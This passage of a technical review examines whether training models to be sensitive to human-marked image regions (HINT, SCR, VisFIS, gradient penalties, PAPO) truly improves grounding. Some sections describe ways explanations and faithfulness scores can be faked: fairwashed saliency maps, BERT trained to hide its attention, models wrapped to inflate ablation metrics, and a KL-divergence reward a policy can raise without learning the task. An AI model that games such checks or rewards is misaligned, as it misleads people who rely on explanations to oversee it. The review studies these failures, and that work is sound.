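| HINT, random, fixed | 72.0 | 48.1 | 59.5 |
| HINT, random, redrawn | 71.9 | 48.1 | 59.4 |
| SCR, human | 75.9 | 49.1 | 61.3 |
| SCR, irrelevant | 75.7 | 49.2 | 59.1 |
| SCR, random, fixed | 70.0 | 49.1 | 61.4 |
| SCR, random, redrawn | 69.6 | 49.2 | 61.5 |
| Penalty without cues | 78.0 | 48.9 | 62.6 |

On the VQA-CPv2 test, the kind of cue changed the result by at most 0.2 points. In statistical tests, the cues did not differ significantly from one another (p-values of 0.3 or more), but every version differed clearly from UpDn alone.

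The versions also tended to get the same questions right. With irrelevant or random cues, HINT agreed with its human-cue version on 90% to 92% of test questions, meaning that both were right or both were wrong. For SCR, agreement was 89% to 92%. Agreement with UpDn alone was lower, at 81% to 86%, partly because two models whose accuracies differ by eight points can agree on at most 92% of questions. HINT's three wrong-cue versions agreed with one another more often than with the human-cue version, on 94% to 97% of questions. The human cues therefore had some influence on which questions HINT got right, but almost none on its overall accuracy.

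### Why weaker priors explain the gain

Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the extra training weakened the language prior. Almost all of the gain came from yes-or-no questions. "No" is the more common answer to these in the training set and "yes" in the test set, so a model can improve its test score just by answering "no" less often. HINT with human cues raised accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 41.1% to 65.2%, and SCR raised it to 70.3%. With random cues, accuracy was higher, at about 67% for HINT and 74.7% for SCR. Accuracy on questions about numbers, which often require finding and counting objects, stayed between 11% and 14% throughout.

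In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney, Kafle, Shrestha, Kanan and colleagues (2020) traced the problem to the design of the benchmark, VQA-CP. Each group of questions goes entirely into either the training set or the test set, so the two answer distributions are roughly the inverse of each other, and answers that are common in training tend to be rare in the test. A model can therefore gain accuracy by avoiding answers that were common in training. Teney and colleagues devised several deliberately crude methods, including one that answers at random, that beat the best published results on some question types. VQA-CP also has no official validation set, so most researchers had used the test set to choose their settings, which strongly affected accuracy on yes-or-no questions.

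One of the crude methods closely resembles training for input sensitivity. It pairs each question with a random image and penalizes the model for giving the original answer a high probability. This directly widens the gap between the answer's probability with the right image and its probability with a wrong one. Teney and colleagues included the method to show how easily a method can exploit the benchmark.

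HINT's formula also suggests why random cues can act as a general constraint on the model. When the random ranking changes on every pass, the model orders each pair of regions wrongly about half the time, whatever importances it assigns. The average penalty is then half the sum of |α₁ − α₂| over all pairs, and training can lower it only by making the regions' importances more alike, regardless of where the evidence is.

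Shrestha and colleagues tested their explanation with a penalty that uses neither cues nor saliency maps:

L = BCE(P, A) + λ · BCE(P, 0)

P is the list of the model's scores, A is the list of correct scores, and BCE (binary cross-entropy) is the usual penalty for wrong scores, applied to each answer separately. The second term pushes the scores of all answers, including the right one, toward zero. The model reached 48.9% with this term applied to a fixed 1% of the training questions, and 48.2% with it applied to all of them.

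A small calculation shows how such a penalty can weaken a prior. Suppose the answer to one kind of question is "no" 90% of the time in training. A model that uses only the question will learn scores of 0.9 for "no" and 0.1 for "yes". With λ = 1, the penalty halves the best scores to 0.45 and 0.05. "No" still scores higher, but its lead shrinks from 4.4 to 2.7 in log-odds, the scale on which the network's last layer adds up evidence. Weaker evidence from the image can now overturn that lead, even though the model has not become any better at reading images.

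Training accuracy on VQA-CPv2 fell by 8 to 14 points under HINT and SCR, and accuracy on VQAv2 also fell. Shrestha and colleagues argue that a grounded model should do well on both training and test data. The fall alone is weak evidence against grounding, because a model that relied on the image instead of a prior that holds in the training data could get some training questions wrong that the prior would have gotten right. The random cues are stronger evidence, since they produced similar losses and the same gain in test accuracy.

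Selvaraju and colleagues reported a slight improvement on VQAv2, and Shrestha and colleagues also found one when they fine-tuned on the whole training set. But when they fine-tuned on only the questions with cues, as in the VQA-CPv2 experiments, accuracy on VQAv2 kept falling during training.

### What the human cues did change

The human cues did shift the models' sensitivity somewhat toward relevant regions. Shrestha and colleagues counted a correct answer as properly grounded if the region it was most sensitive to was among the three most relevant according to people. By this measure, 29.76% of HINT's correct answers and 19.78% of SCR's were properly grounded, both higher than with irrelevant or random cues. Picking one of the 36 regions at random would succeed about 8% of the time. Still, at least 70% of each method's correct answers failed the test.

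The models' ranking of regions correlated only weakly with the human ranking in every case. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation was 0.01 for UpDn alone on VQA-CPv2. HINT raised it to 0.10 with human cues and to 0.05 or 0.06 even with random ones. SCR's correlation was higher with irrelevant cues (0.06) than with human ones (0.03).

Although SCR's totals were equal with human and random cues, its scores differed by question type. On questions with answers other than yes, no or a number, SCR scored 48.0% with human cues and 45.1% with random ones, against 47.2% for UpDn alone. Random cues offset this by scoring higher on yes-or-no questions. The right cues may therefore have helped a little where a weaker prior is less useful, though the improvement over UpDn was under one point.

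### A similar pattern in X-rays

The chest X-ray experiments by Viviano and colleagues show a similar pattern of gains and losses. They trained each method both on data whose shortcut reversed in the test and on data without such a shift. The table gives the AUC for the two-hospital task (detecting an enlarged heart) and the pneumonia task.

| Training method | Enlarged heart, shift | Enlarged heart, no shift | Pneumonia, shift | Pneumonia, no shift |
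|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Only images with scrambled backgrounds | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Matching responses to whole and scrambled images | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| GradMask (gradient penalty) | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.75 |

All three methods helped when the data shifted. Without a shift, the two that used scrambled backgrounds hurt performance, while the gradient penalty made little difference. This is what we would expect if the methods work by making the model discard information, which helps when that information is misleading and hurts when it is useful.

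On the heart images too, better accuracy did not reliably come with better maps. With a shift, training on scrambled backgrounds gave the best AUC, although the overlap between its maps and the relevant area fell from 0.40 to 0.38. Without a shift, GradMask raised the overlap from 0.48 to 0.55 but the AUC by only 0.01. With a shift, however, GradMask and the matching method improved both the maps and the AUC. These experiments compared methods rather than masks, so they can't show how much of any gain depended on the mask being in the right place.

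### A method that needs the right cues

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VISFIS*, accepted the criticism of HINT and SCR and looked for a method that would fail with random cues. VisFIS adds four objectives to ordinary training:

- **Sufficiency:** give the right answer when only the relevant regions remain and the others are blanked out.
- **Uncertainty:** spread probability evenly over all answers when only irrelevant regions remain.
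- **Invariance:** have gradients near zero on irrelevant regions, much like the original gradient penalty.
- **Alignment:** have a saliency map similar to the human one.

Ying and colleagues used a milder shift than the one in VQA-CPv2, putting 80% of each group of questions on one side of the split and 20% on the other. They chose their settings without using the shifted test data. The table shows UpDn's accuracy in percent on CLEVR-XAI, a set of computer-generated scenes in which the relevant objects are known exactly.

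| Training | Ordinary test | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|
| UpDn alone | 71.4 | 36.8 |
| Random regions blanked, no cues | 71.7 | 39.1 |
| HINT | 71.3 | 38.0 |
| SCR | 71.5 | 37.3 |
| VisFIS, right cues | 72.8 | 43.8 |
| VisFIS, all cues random | 69.7 | 33.3 |
| VisFIS, random cues for sufficiency only | 69.9 | 36.7 |
| VisFIS, random cues for uncertainty only | 72.5 | 41.9 |
| VisFIS, random cues for alignment only | 71.3 | 39.6 |
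| VisFIS, random cues for invariance only | 72.6 | 44.2 |

HINT and SCR gained little here. VisFIS gained seven points on the shifted test and lost the whole gain when all the cues were random. It also beat UpDn by two to three points on the shifted tests for two sets of real photographs, and lost those gains with random cues.

VisFIS depends on the right cues mainly through its sufficiency objective. When only that objective was given random cues, accuracy fell back to the level of UpDn. This is probably because a fixed random mask often hides the evidence, so the model learns to produce the right answer without it, which encourages guessing from the prior. The sufficiency objective trains the model on altered images and does not use a saliency map or sensitivity score.

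Alignment, the objective closest to HINT, also lost about four points with random cues. This is evidence that training on a map can use the content of the cues when they are precise. Under the invariance objective, accuracy on the shifted test was slightly higher with random cues than with the right ones, so the right cues added nothing measurable through that objective, even though it is part of a method that works.

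Wrong cues can also lower a model's score. VisFIS with random cues scored 3.5 points below UpDn, so the 10.5-point gap between right and random cues overstates what the right cues added. With the right cues, VisFIS scored 7 points above UpDn, but blanking out random regions, redrawn throughout training, gained 2.3 points without any cues. The fairest estimate of what the right cues added is the remaining 4.7 points.

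Ying and colleagues also suggest why a more human-like map may not mean a more accurate model. They checked how well each map predicted the effect of keeping or removing the regions it highlighted. Among the maps that predicted this well, the model answered correctly about 90% of the time when the map was most human-like and about 12.5% of the time when it was least human-like. Among the maps that predicted it badly, similarity to the human map was essentially unrelated to accuracy. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that a human-like map is informative only if it also reflects how the model works.

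### Was the evidence in the input at all?

Reich and Schultz (2024) raised a different objection in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*. UpDn receives only an object detector's description of the photograph. If the detector mistakes a cow for a horse, a cue on that region trains the model to answer "cow" from a description of a horse.

To see how often this happens, Reich and Schultz replaced the usual features with readable ones that encode each object's name, attributes and location. They used GQA, a dataset that lists the objects needed to answer each question. Only 30% of the training questions had all the necessary content in the model's input. The usual way of assigning cues, by location alone, marked 5.4 objects per question on average, but only 2.6 also had the right content, so many of the supposedly correct cues were wrong.

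They then supplied the missing content during training and retested the methods. The table gives accuracy on shifted test questions where the detector had found everything needed.

| Added training | Ordinary features | Content supplied, cues by location | Content supplied, cues by content |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| HINT | 54.8 | 63.4 | 64.2 |
| SCR | 56.1 | 63.9 | 64.3 |
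| Attention alignment | 55.3 | 64.0 | 66.2 |
| VisFIS | 57.6 | 66.4 | 68.8 |

Supplying the content improved UpDn by 6.6 points without any cues. Adding the cues gained less than two more points for HINT and SCR, and 6.3 for VisFIS. More accurate cues helped every method, which suggests that their content matters. The older methods did worse with LXMERT, a more powerful model. HINT lowered its accuracy from 69.9% to 67.7% and SCR barely changed it, while VisFIS raised it to 72.7%.

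Reich and Schultz found no consistent benefit on VQA-HAT, which uses the same kind of human attention maps as HINT. They point out that the dataset's questions often require common sense and its images have labels for only 80 kinds of object, so the missing content is hard to identify and supply. They did not report a test with random cues, so some of the gains on GQA could have come from the extra training.

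Their objection helps explain why the human cues in the earlier experiments added so little, but it does not justify the original interpretation of HINT and SCR. Even if many of the human cues were wrong, random cues still produced the full gain of eight or nine points. A gain counts as grounding only if training on wrong cues does not produce it. Because wrong cues can hurt performance, the method must also beat a version trained without cues.

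## Can the score rise while the answers stay the same?

All four measures of input sensitivity can rise while a model keeps giving the same answers to every ordinary input. How this happens and what kind of test would reveal it depend on the measure.

### Gradients that don't affect the answer

A classifier first computes a raw score, or logit, fᵢ(x) for each answer i. A function called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

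pᵢ(x) = exp(fᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x))

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, consider what happens when someone adds the same function g(x) to every logit:

exp(fᵢ + g) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ + g) = e^g · exp(fᵢ) / ( e^g · Σⱼ exp(fⱼ) ) = pᵢ

Adding the same function g(x) to every logit fᵢ(x) leaves every probability unchanged for every input, because the factor e^g cancels in the softmax. But the gradient of each logit changes from ∇fᵢ to ∇fᵢ + ∇g, and g can be any smooth function. If g is 100 times the brightness of a corner pixel, every logit's gradient at that pixel rises by 100, although the pixel has no more influence on the answer than before.

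In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) did this to VGG19, a standard image classifier. They summed the activity in the top-left position of a late layer, multiplied the sum by 10, and added the result to every logit. They then drew maps with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a late layer to mark regions of the image. In a photograph of a soccer ball, the map based on logits moved from the ball to the top-left corner. Further training would not move the map back, because the loss doesn't depend on the added term.

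The trick does not work on gradients of the probabilities. The log-probability of answer i has the gradient:

∇ log pᵢ = ∇fᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ ∇fⱼ

Adding g to every logit adds ∇g to the first term and Σⱼ pⱼ ∇g to the second. Because the probabilities sum to 1, the second addition also equals ∇g, and the two cancel. In Lerma and Lucas's experiment, the map based on probabilities kept highlighting the ball. The original gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues uses log-probabilities, so adding g doesn't change it either. Many saliency maps do change, since researchers usually compute them from the logits.

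Gradients of probabilities have a different weakness. They can change a lot while the probabilities barely change, which Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate by adding a tiny, rapid ripple to the loss. Suppose x is a pixel's brightness, from 0 to 1, and we add the ripple 0.001 sin(10,000x) to an output. The output changes by at most 0.001, but its gradient changes by up to 10, because the ripple's slope is 10 cos(10,000x). If the output is the logit of an answer with probability 0.9, the probability changes by less than 0.0001, while the slope of its logarithm changes by up to about 1.

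The ripple repeats every 0.0006 in brightness, but neighboring brightness levels in an ordinary digital image are about 0.004 apart, so no series of real photographs would show its shape. The ripple would barely affect an ablation test, because replacing the pixel's value can change the ripple's contribution by at most 0.002.

### Training a model to have a chosen map

The ripple shows what is mathematically possible, but a network might never learn anything like it. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) showed that training can produce a similar effect. Real data fill only a thin slice of the space of possible inputs, since most combinations of pixels look like static. Ordinary training determines the model's outputs within that slice but barely constrains the slopes in directions leading out of it, which are also part of the gradient.

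Their simplest example is a bank that scores loan applicants by 0.9 · gender + 0.1 · income, where gender is 1 for men and −1 for women. The bank then adds taxes as an input. Every applicant pays 40% of income in tax, so 0.4 · income − taxes is always zero, and the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the score without changing any decision. The score becomes:

0.9 · gender + 400.1 · income − 1,000 · taxes

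The gradient now suggests that the decision depends almost entirely on money, although the bank discriminates exactly as before. The difference would show only if an applicant's income changed while their taxes stayed the same, which never happens in the data.

Anders and colleagues proved a general version for data that vary in only d independent ways among D input elements. For any classifier and any target map, there is another classifier that gives the same outputs on all the data and whose gradients match the target with a mean squared error of at most d/D, on a suitable scale. They then trained copies of image classifiers using a loss with two terms, one for matching the original's outputs and one for producing a map in the shape of the number 42. The copies' maps showed a 42, including on test images, and accuracy changed by only about 0.2%. Training with an attribution prior also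 uses one loss term for the answers and another for the map.

One remedy is to keep only the part of the gradient that lies along directions in which real data vary. This made the maps much harder to manipulate, but estimating those directions for one set of small photographs took about 48 hours on four graphics processors.

### A zero gradient at every training example

The penalties of 2017 and later push the gradient on a distractor toward zero. Even if a penalty succeeds perfectly on every training example, the distractor can still influence the output. Suppose a distractor x takes only the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 in the training data, and the model's output is:

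f(x) = x − sin(2πx) / (2π)

The slope is 1 − cos(2πx), which is zero at every whole number. The training points are all whole numbers, so the penalty is zero. The output still rises from 0 to 3 as the distractor goes from 0 to 3, because the slope is positive between the training points.

In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) proved that, for a family of smooth random functions, a gradient penalty controls the function between training points only if the function is very smooth. Forcing a model to be that smooth can also weaken its response to the evidence. In a small demonstration with two input features, a network's decision boundary ignored the distractor at every training point but curved between those points, and strong smoothing straightened it.

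Heo and colleagues recommend changing the distractor during training while still requiring the right answer. One version, PGD, searches for the most damaging change. Another, IBP, calculates bounds that cover every change within a given range. The table gives each model's accuracy, in percent, on the group of test images where it did worst.

| Training | Decoy digits | Plant disease | Skin lesions |
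|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| PGD | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| IBP | 47.6 | 73.8 | 64.2 |
| PGD and gradient penalty | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |
| IBP and gradient penalty | 95.0 | 80.1 | 65.2 |

The gradient penalty had reached 99% on the original Decoy MNIST, but the decoy digits here are harder because the decoy fills half the image and switches sides at random. The plant results probably overstate how well the new methods work, because the test replaced each background with a flat color, which resembles the changes used in their training.

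The size of the gradient on the decoy digits revealed little about accuracy. The typical decoy gradient was 0.0023 after training with the penalty and 6.7 with IBP, nearly 3,000 times as large. A score based only on the absolute gradient would have ranked the penalty far above IBP, but their average accuracy was about the same, at 72.5% and 68.1%. The penalty had also made the gradients on the digit small, so the decoy's gradient was still 26% as large as the digit's, compared with 5% for IBP. Combining the two methods raised average accuracy to 96.9%.

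### Does a correction under one map show up in another?

If a penalty really removes a shortcut, maps that the penalty did not use should also stop highlighting it. Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, checked this on the original kind of Decoy MNIST, with small gray squares in the corners. (XIL, explanatory interactive learning, is training in which people correct a model's explanations.)

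They compared four maps: input gradients, Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and LIME. Integrated gradients resembles expected gradients but starts from one fixed baseline image. LIME switches image regions on and off and fits a simple model to the results. The table shows test accuracy and the share of the gray square that each map marked as important, both in percent.

| Training | Test accuracy | Input gradients | Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients | LIME |
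|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.9 | 23.1 | 38.7 | 41.3 | 59.8 |
| Penalty on input gradients | 98.8 | 0.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 | 32.1 |
| Penalty on Grad-CAM | 97.4 | 11.9 | 1.5 | 21.0 | 33.3 |
| HINT | 96.6 | 21.9 | 46.8 | 40.3 | 53.8 |
| Corrected images added | 98.9 | 7.3 | 14.7 | 19.0 | 36.9 |
| Three penalties combined | 98.3 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 27.9 |

The correction carried over only partly. The model trained with a penalty on input gradients looks perfect under two maps, but LIME still marks a third of the square. Friedrich and colleagues take this to mean that the model still relies on the wrong reasons. However, on test images with random squares, the model matched the 98.8% accuracy of a network trained without any squares, which suggests that it doesn't. LIME probably overstates the square's influence at least somewhat, and Friedrich and colleagues also question how reliable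 the maps are.

HINT shows the opposite mismatch, raising accuracy to 96.6% even though three of the maps barely changed and Grad-CAM marked more of the square than before. On a similar dataset of clothing pictures, HINT left accuracy at 58.2%, almost the same as with ordinary training. Combining three penalties made more of the maps look right but didn't improve accuracy over the best single penalty. Agreement among several maps is therefore weak evidence when training has targeted those maps.

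Some saliency maps can change even when the model's behavior does not. In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) took a digit classifier that reads brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, shifted the scale to run from −1 to 0, and adjusted the first layer to compensate. The original and adjusted networks gave the same answers and had the same input gradients. But multiplying the gradient by the input, a common way to draw a map, gave different results for the two networks. So did integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline.

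### Moving attention without changing what the model uses

A model's attention weights are just as easy to change. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, chose words that a model needed for its task and added a penalty for attending to them:

R = −λ log(1 − a)

where a is the share of attention on those words and λ sets the strength. In one test, each input combined a movie review with an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia, and the model had to tell whether the review was positive. BERT, an early language model, scored 90.8% with the review and 50.4% without it, so it clearly needed the review.

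The penalty cut the review's share of attention, averaged over heads, from 59% to less than 0.001%, but accuracy was still 90.6%. Since attention adds up to 100%, the share on everything else, including the Wikipedia sentence, rose from 41% to nearly 100%. By this measure, the model had become far more sensitive to text that was useless for the task. Checking the heads one by one would not have revealed the problem. Pruthi and colleagues also tried penalizing the head that attended most to the review, and the review's share fell from 96.2% to about 0.001% while accuracy stayed above 90%.

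They found two ways in which models got around the penalty:

- **Moving the information.** A recurrent network, which reads words in sequence, copied information from the penalized words into its representations of neighboring words. On a task that depended entirely on pronouns, it still got over 99% right after the researchers set the attention on the pronouns to zero.
- **Making the signal larger.** A simpler model that could not move information between words gave the penalized words larger internal vectors. A weight of 0.01 on a vector 100 times as long contributes as much as a weight of 1 on the original.

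### Why masked inputs are a special case

Ablation compares the model's outputs before and after a large change to the input, so a ripple or a shift in the logits can't affect it much. But the masked input may be unlike anything in the model's training data. Training then hasn't determined how the model should respond, so a large change in its output need not mean that the missing part was important.

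Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, found this problem in ordinary models not trained to raise a score. They blacked out small patches of photographs and gave them to ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. With half of each image missing, the model's answers shifted toward a few unrelated categories, such as "maze", "carton" and "crossword puzzle", which a grid of black squares does resemble a bit. The answers changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were blacked out first, and with a quarter of the image gone they had little connection to the original picture.

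This also undermined a common test of saliency maps, which removes the regions a map ranks highest and measures how soon the answer changes. On ResNet-50, removing random regions changed the answer about as quickly as removing the ones LIME selected.

Jain and colleagues reduced the bias by using vision transformers, which process an image as a set of separate patches. This let them drop patches entirely instead of painting them black, and the model's answers stayed reasonable. Training ResNet-50 on images with half of their patches blacked out also reduced the bias. Both changes address accidental reactions to a mask, but a model can still learn to recognize that something is missing and respond to that.

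### Raising ablation scores on purpose

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, built models that do exactly this. They targeted two scores that *Noiser* (2025) still describes as widely used. Let ŷ be the model's answer to a text x, and e the words that a saliency map marks as most important, here the top 10%. The scores are:

comprehensiveness = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without e)

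sufficiency = p(ŷ | e alone) − p(ŷ | x)

Comprehensiveness is high when the model loses confidence without the marked words, and sufficiency is high when those words alone make it confident. Hsia and colleagues reversed the usual sign of sufficiency so that higher is better for both. Adding the two cancels p(ŷ | x), so the sum can't exceed 1. Adding 1 to the sum gives the score F that Chen and colleagues used in their penalty on image backgrounds.

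The method wraps an existing model in three steps:

1. Train a second model, the detector, to tell whole texts from texts with only the marked words and texts with the marked words removed. For masked texts, it also learns which answer the original model had given.
2. If the text is whole, pass it to the original model and return its usual answer.
3. If only the marked words remain, give the original answer a probability of 1. If the marked words are missing, give it a probability of 0.

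Wrapping therefore changes only the model's confidence on masked texts. Its behavior and saliency maps on whole texts stay the same. The table shows the scores on movie reviews before and after wrapping. The F1 score, which measures how well the model classifies whole reviews, stayed at 92.4.

| How the words were chosen | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 → 0.89 | −0.11 → −0.09 |
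| Integrated gradients | 0.26 → 0.83 | −0.08 → −0.09 |
| LIME | 0.38 → 0.82 | −0.01 → 0.00 |
| At random | 0.01 → 0.65 | −0.06 → 0.12 |

Words picked at random scored higher on comprehensiveness after wrapping than any real saliency map had before it. Sufficiency rose less because the original model was already 85.8% confident on average when it saw only the marked words. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, comprehensiveness rose by 0.63 on average and sufficiency by 0.20, again with no change in F1. On two other datasets, F1 fell by up to 1.5 points for some maps, presumably because the detector sometimes misclassified a whole text as masked.

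The detectors correctly identified the type of text and the associated answer 78% to nearly 100% of the time, depending on the dataset and the map. Deleting words instead of covering them therefore provides no protection.

One proposed remedy, EVAL-X, scores the marked words using a separate model trained on randomly masked texts, so it is used to masking. Hsia and colleagues found a way to pass this test too. They took the original model's answer and marked the ten words in the review most typical of that answer in the training data, without checking whether the model had used them. The separate model recovered the correct label from those words 83.7% of the time, close enough to the original model's 92.5% to pass.

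### Counting wheels

The KL divergence between answers with and without the evidence has the same weakness. Suppose two models are asked how many wheels a vehicle has, and the only options are 4 and 3. One model counts the wheels in the picture. When the picture is masked, it gives "4" a probability of 0.8 because most vehicles have four wheels. The other model answers "4" whenever it sees a picture and "3" whenever it detects a mask, without ever counting.

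| Model | Picture | Probability of "4" with the picture | Probability of "4" with the picture masked | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts wheels | Four-wheeled car | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.037 |
| Detects masking | Four-wheeled car | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.146 |
| Counts wheels | Three-wheeled car | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.146 |
| Detects masking | Three-wheeled car | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.146 |

On the ordinary car, both models answer correctly and with the same confidence, but the one that never counts scores 31 times as high. The counting model scores low because "4" is a good guess even when the picture is masked, so seeing the picture changes its answer little. The model that never counts scores high only because it guesses badly when the picture is masked. A policy rewarded for increasing the KL divergence can therefore do so without learning to count.

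Only the counting model answers "3" for the three-wheeled car, but the two models' KL divergences on that picture are equal. Adding more unusual vehicles to the test would not make the score reliable. If 5 pictures in 100 showed three-wheeled vehicles, the counting model would get every answer right and average 0.092 nats, while the mask detector would get 95% right and average 1.146 nats.

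## Does rewarding a model for depending on its image improve its answers?

The model that detects masking without counting wheels is hypothetical. In practice, methods that reward a model for depending on its image also reward correct answers, and reading the image may be the easiest way to earn both rewards. Experiments with three recent methods test this on problems with diagrams, charts and photographs. Each method uses the KL divergence to measure how much the model's predictions change when the image is removed. Perception-Aware Policy Optimization (PAPO) adds the divergence to the training objective, while the two later methods use it to choose which words of an answer the model learns from.

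### Adding the divergence to the objective

Wang and colleagues designed PAPO after studying how models trained with GRPO fail. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an open vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, on about 39,000 problems in subjects such as math and science. They then sorted 200 of its errors by hand and attributed 67% to mistakes in perception, such as matching a label in a diagram to the wrong side. The rest were mistakes in reasoning or arithmetic, or final answers that contradicted the working.

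A PAPO training step works as follows:

1. The policy samples five answers to a question about an image, and a simple program checks whether each is correct.
2. The training code divides the image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and blacks out each patch with a probability of 60%.
3. The policy generates nothing new. It recomputes the probability of every token in its original answers, this time with the masked image.
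4. The code estimates the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions, multiplies it by a small weight (0.01 or 0.02), and adds it to the GRPO objective.

The estimate for each token is:

r − log r − 1, where r = p(token | question, image) / p(token | question, masked image)

Wang and colleagues justify the term by information gain. An answer that becomes much less likely when most of the image is missing must have relied on information from the image, while one whose probability barely changes may have come from the text. *CFPO* (2026), a successor to PAPO that suppresses visual cues in a similar way and reports better results, also treats a ratio above 1 as a sign of strong grounding.

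But like other measures of sensitivity, the estimate does not depend on which answer is correct. It is positive whenever r differs from 1, whether the image makes a token four times as likely (1.61) or a quarter as likely (0.64). As with the model that detects masking, it can also grow without any change in how the model processes whole images. Weighting the estimate too heavily makes training collapse, so some runs also penalize the entropy (randomness) of both sets of predictions.

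### Gains and baselines

Wang and colleagues tested PAPO on eight benchmarks, adding it to GRPO and to DAPO. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that drops the penalty for moving away from the reference model and skips questions whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong. The table gives average accuracy in percent. The last three rows use stronger baselines from the paper's appendices.

| Model and basic method | All tasks, without PAPO | All tasks, with PAPO | Vision-dependent tasks, without PAPO | Vision-dependent tasks, with PAPO |
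|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, GRPO | 47.9 | 49.9 | 43.0 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, GRPO | 58.8 | 61.7 | 54.1 | 59.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, DAPO | 52.4 | 55.2 | 49.1 | 52.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, DAPO | 55.0 | 63.2 | 51.8 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, GRPO | 46.8 | 49.3 | 44.0 | 46.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, DAPO with entropy penalty | 62.3 | 63.2 | 59.1 | 59.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, GRPO without reference penalty | 50.2 | 53.2 | 45.5 | 49.3 |
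| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, GRPO without reference penalty | 61.3 | 61.5 | 57.9 | 59.2 |

The paper's headline figures are relative gains of 4.4% to 17.5% overall and 8.0% to 19.1% on vision-dependent tasks. The vision-dependent range comes from the two main 7B runs, and the smaller models gained 5.6% to 6.3% on those tasks. The highest gain in each range comes from the 7B DAPO comparison, in which the baseline collapsed late in training. An entropy penalty delayed the collapse and raised that baseline to 62.3%, which left PAPO 0.9 points ahead.

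Removing the reference penalty from GRPO produced most of PAPO's gain on the 7B model by itself, and adding PAPO then contributed only 0.2 points. The 3B model still gained 3 points from PAPO in the same test, although PAPO had the benefit of entropy penalties there and the baseline did not.

The gain over ordinary GRPO at 7B also depends heavily on one benchmark, which tests counting objects in computer-generated scenes. Accuracy there rose from 73.9% to 89.8%, which accounts for about 60% of the total improvement. Counting requires the image, so the model seems to have become better at reading it. But a model can evidently learn to count well without any reward for depending on the image. The 7B model trained with DAPO without PAPO scored 90.1% on the same benchmark, even though its training had collapsed.

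MathVerse, a set of diagram problems, provides some evidence for PAPO. It presents each problem in several versions, moving information from the text into the diagram. For the 7B model trained with GRPO, PAPO raised accuracy by 1.9 points on the whole set and by 3.3 points on the versions that rely most on the diagram. We would expect this pattern if the model had become better at reading diagrams.

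Wang and colleagues also repeated their error analysis and found 30.5% fewer perception errors with PAPO. They then looked at 60 problems where the GRPO model had made a perception error. PAPO answered 41% of them correctly, made another perception error on 24%, and made a different kind of error on 25%. The published shares add up to 90%. These figures need a control because the models answer with some randomness, so a second attempt by the GRPO model would also have fixed some of its errors.

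### Random masks and noise images

Two further experiments give clues about what PAPO teaches. In the first, Wang and colleagues used a separate vision model to find the most salient parts of the image, then masked those parts instead of random ones. Random masking worked better. The opposite might be expected if PAPO works by teaching a model to rely on evidence, because masking the salient parts hides the important objects.

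Their explanation is that covering whole objects makes the model attend to every object indiscriminately. They found little direct support for this in the attention weights, which were spread almost equally widely under both kinds of mask. On problems that only the randomly masked version solved, the other version's errors were mostly perceptual. This is also weak evidence, because most errors in their original analysis were perceptual.

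This result resembles the success of random cues with HINT and SCR, but it is less damaging to the case for grounding. Random cues pointed to the wrong regions, whereas a random mask over 60% of an image usually covers at least part of the evidence. If a label in a diagram spans three patches, the chance that all three stay visible is 0.4³, or about 6%. Salient objects are also not always the evidence, especially in geometry, where the answer may depend on a number in small print beside a line. A better control would mask only regions irrelevant to the question. If that worked equally well, PAPO's benefit could not come from teaching the model which evidence matters.

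Wang and colleagues advise against blacking out the entire image because it encourages the model to attend to the image "regardless of its content", which is spurious sensitivity. But the 3B model trained this way averaged 48.5%, compared with 47.9% for GRPO and 49.3% for a PAPO run with 60% masking. Some of the benefit may therefore come from a signal that carries no information about which part of the image matters.

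The second experiment tested whether PAPO makes models rely on images they should ignore. Wang and colleagues took text-only questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and added images of pure noise. The 3B model scored 40.7% with PAPO and 39.3% with GRPO. The 7B model scored 50.6% with PAPO and 50.8% with GRPO.

PAPO therefore did not make the models rely on every image they are given. This is relevant to the fourth condition for grounding, that irrelevant changes should not change the answer, but the test is easy. Noise looks nothing like the training images, so a model could learn to ignore it and still be misled by an ordinary photograph unrelated to the question.

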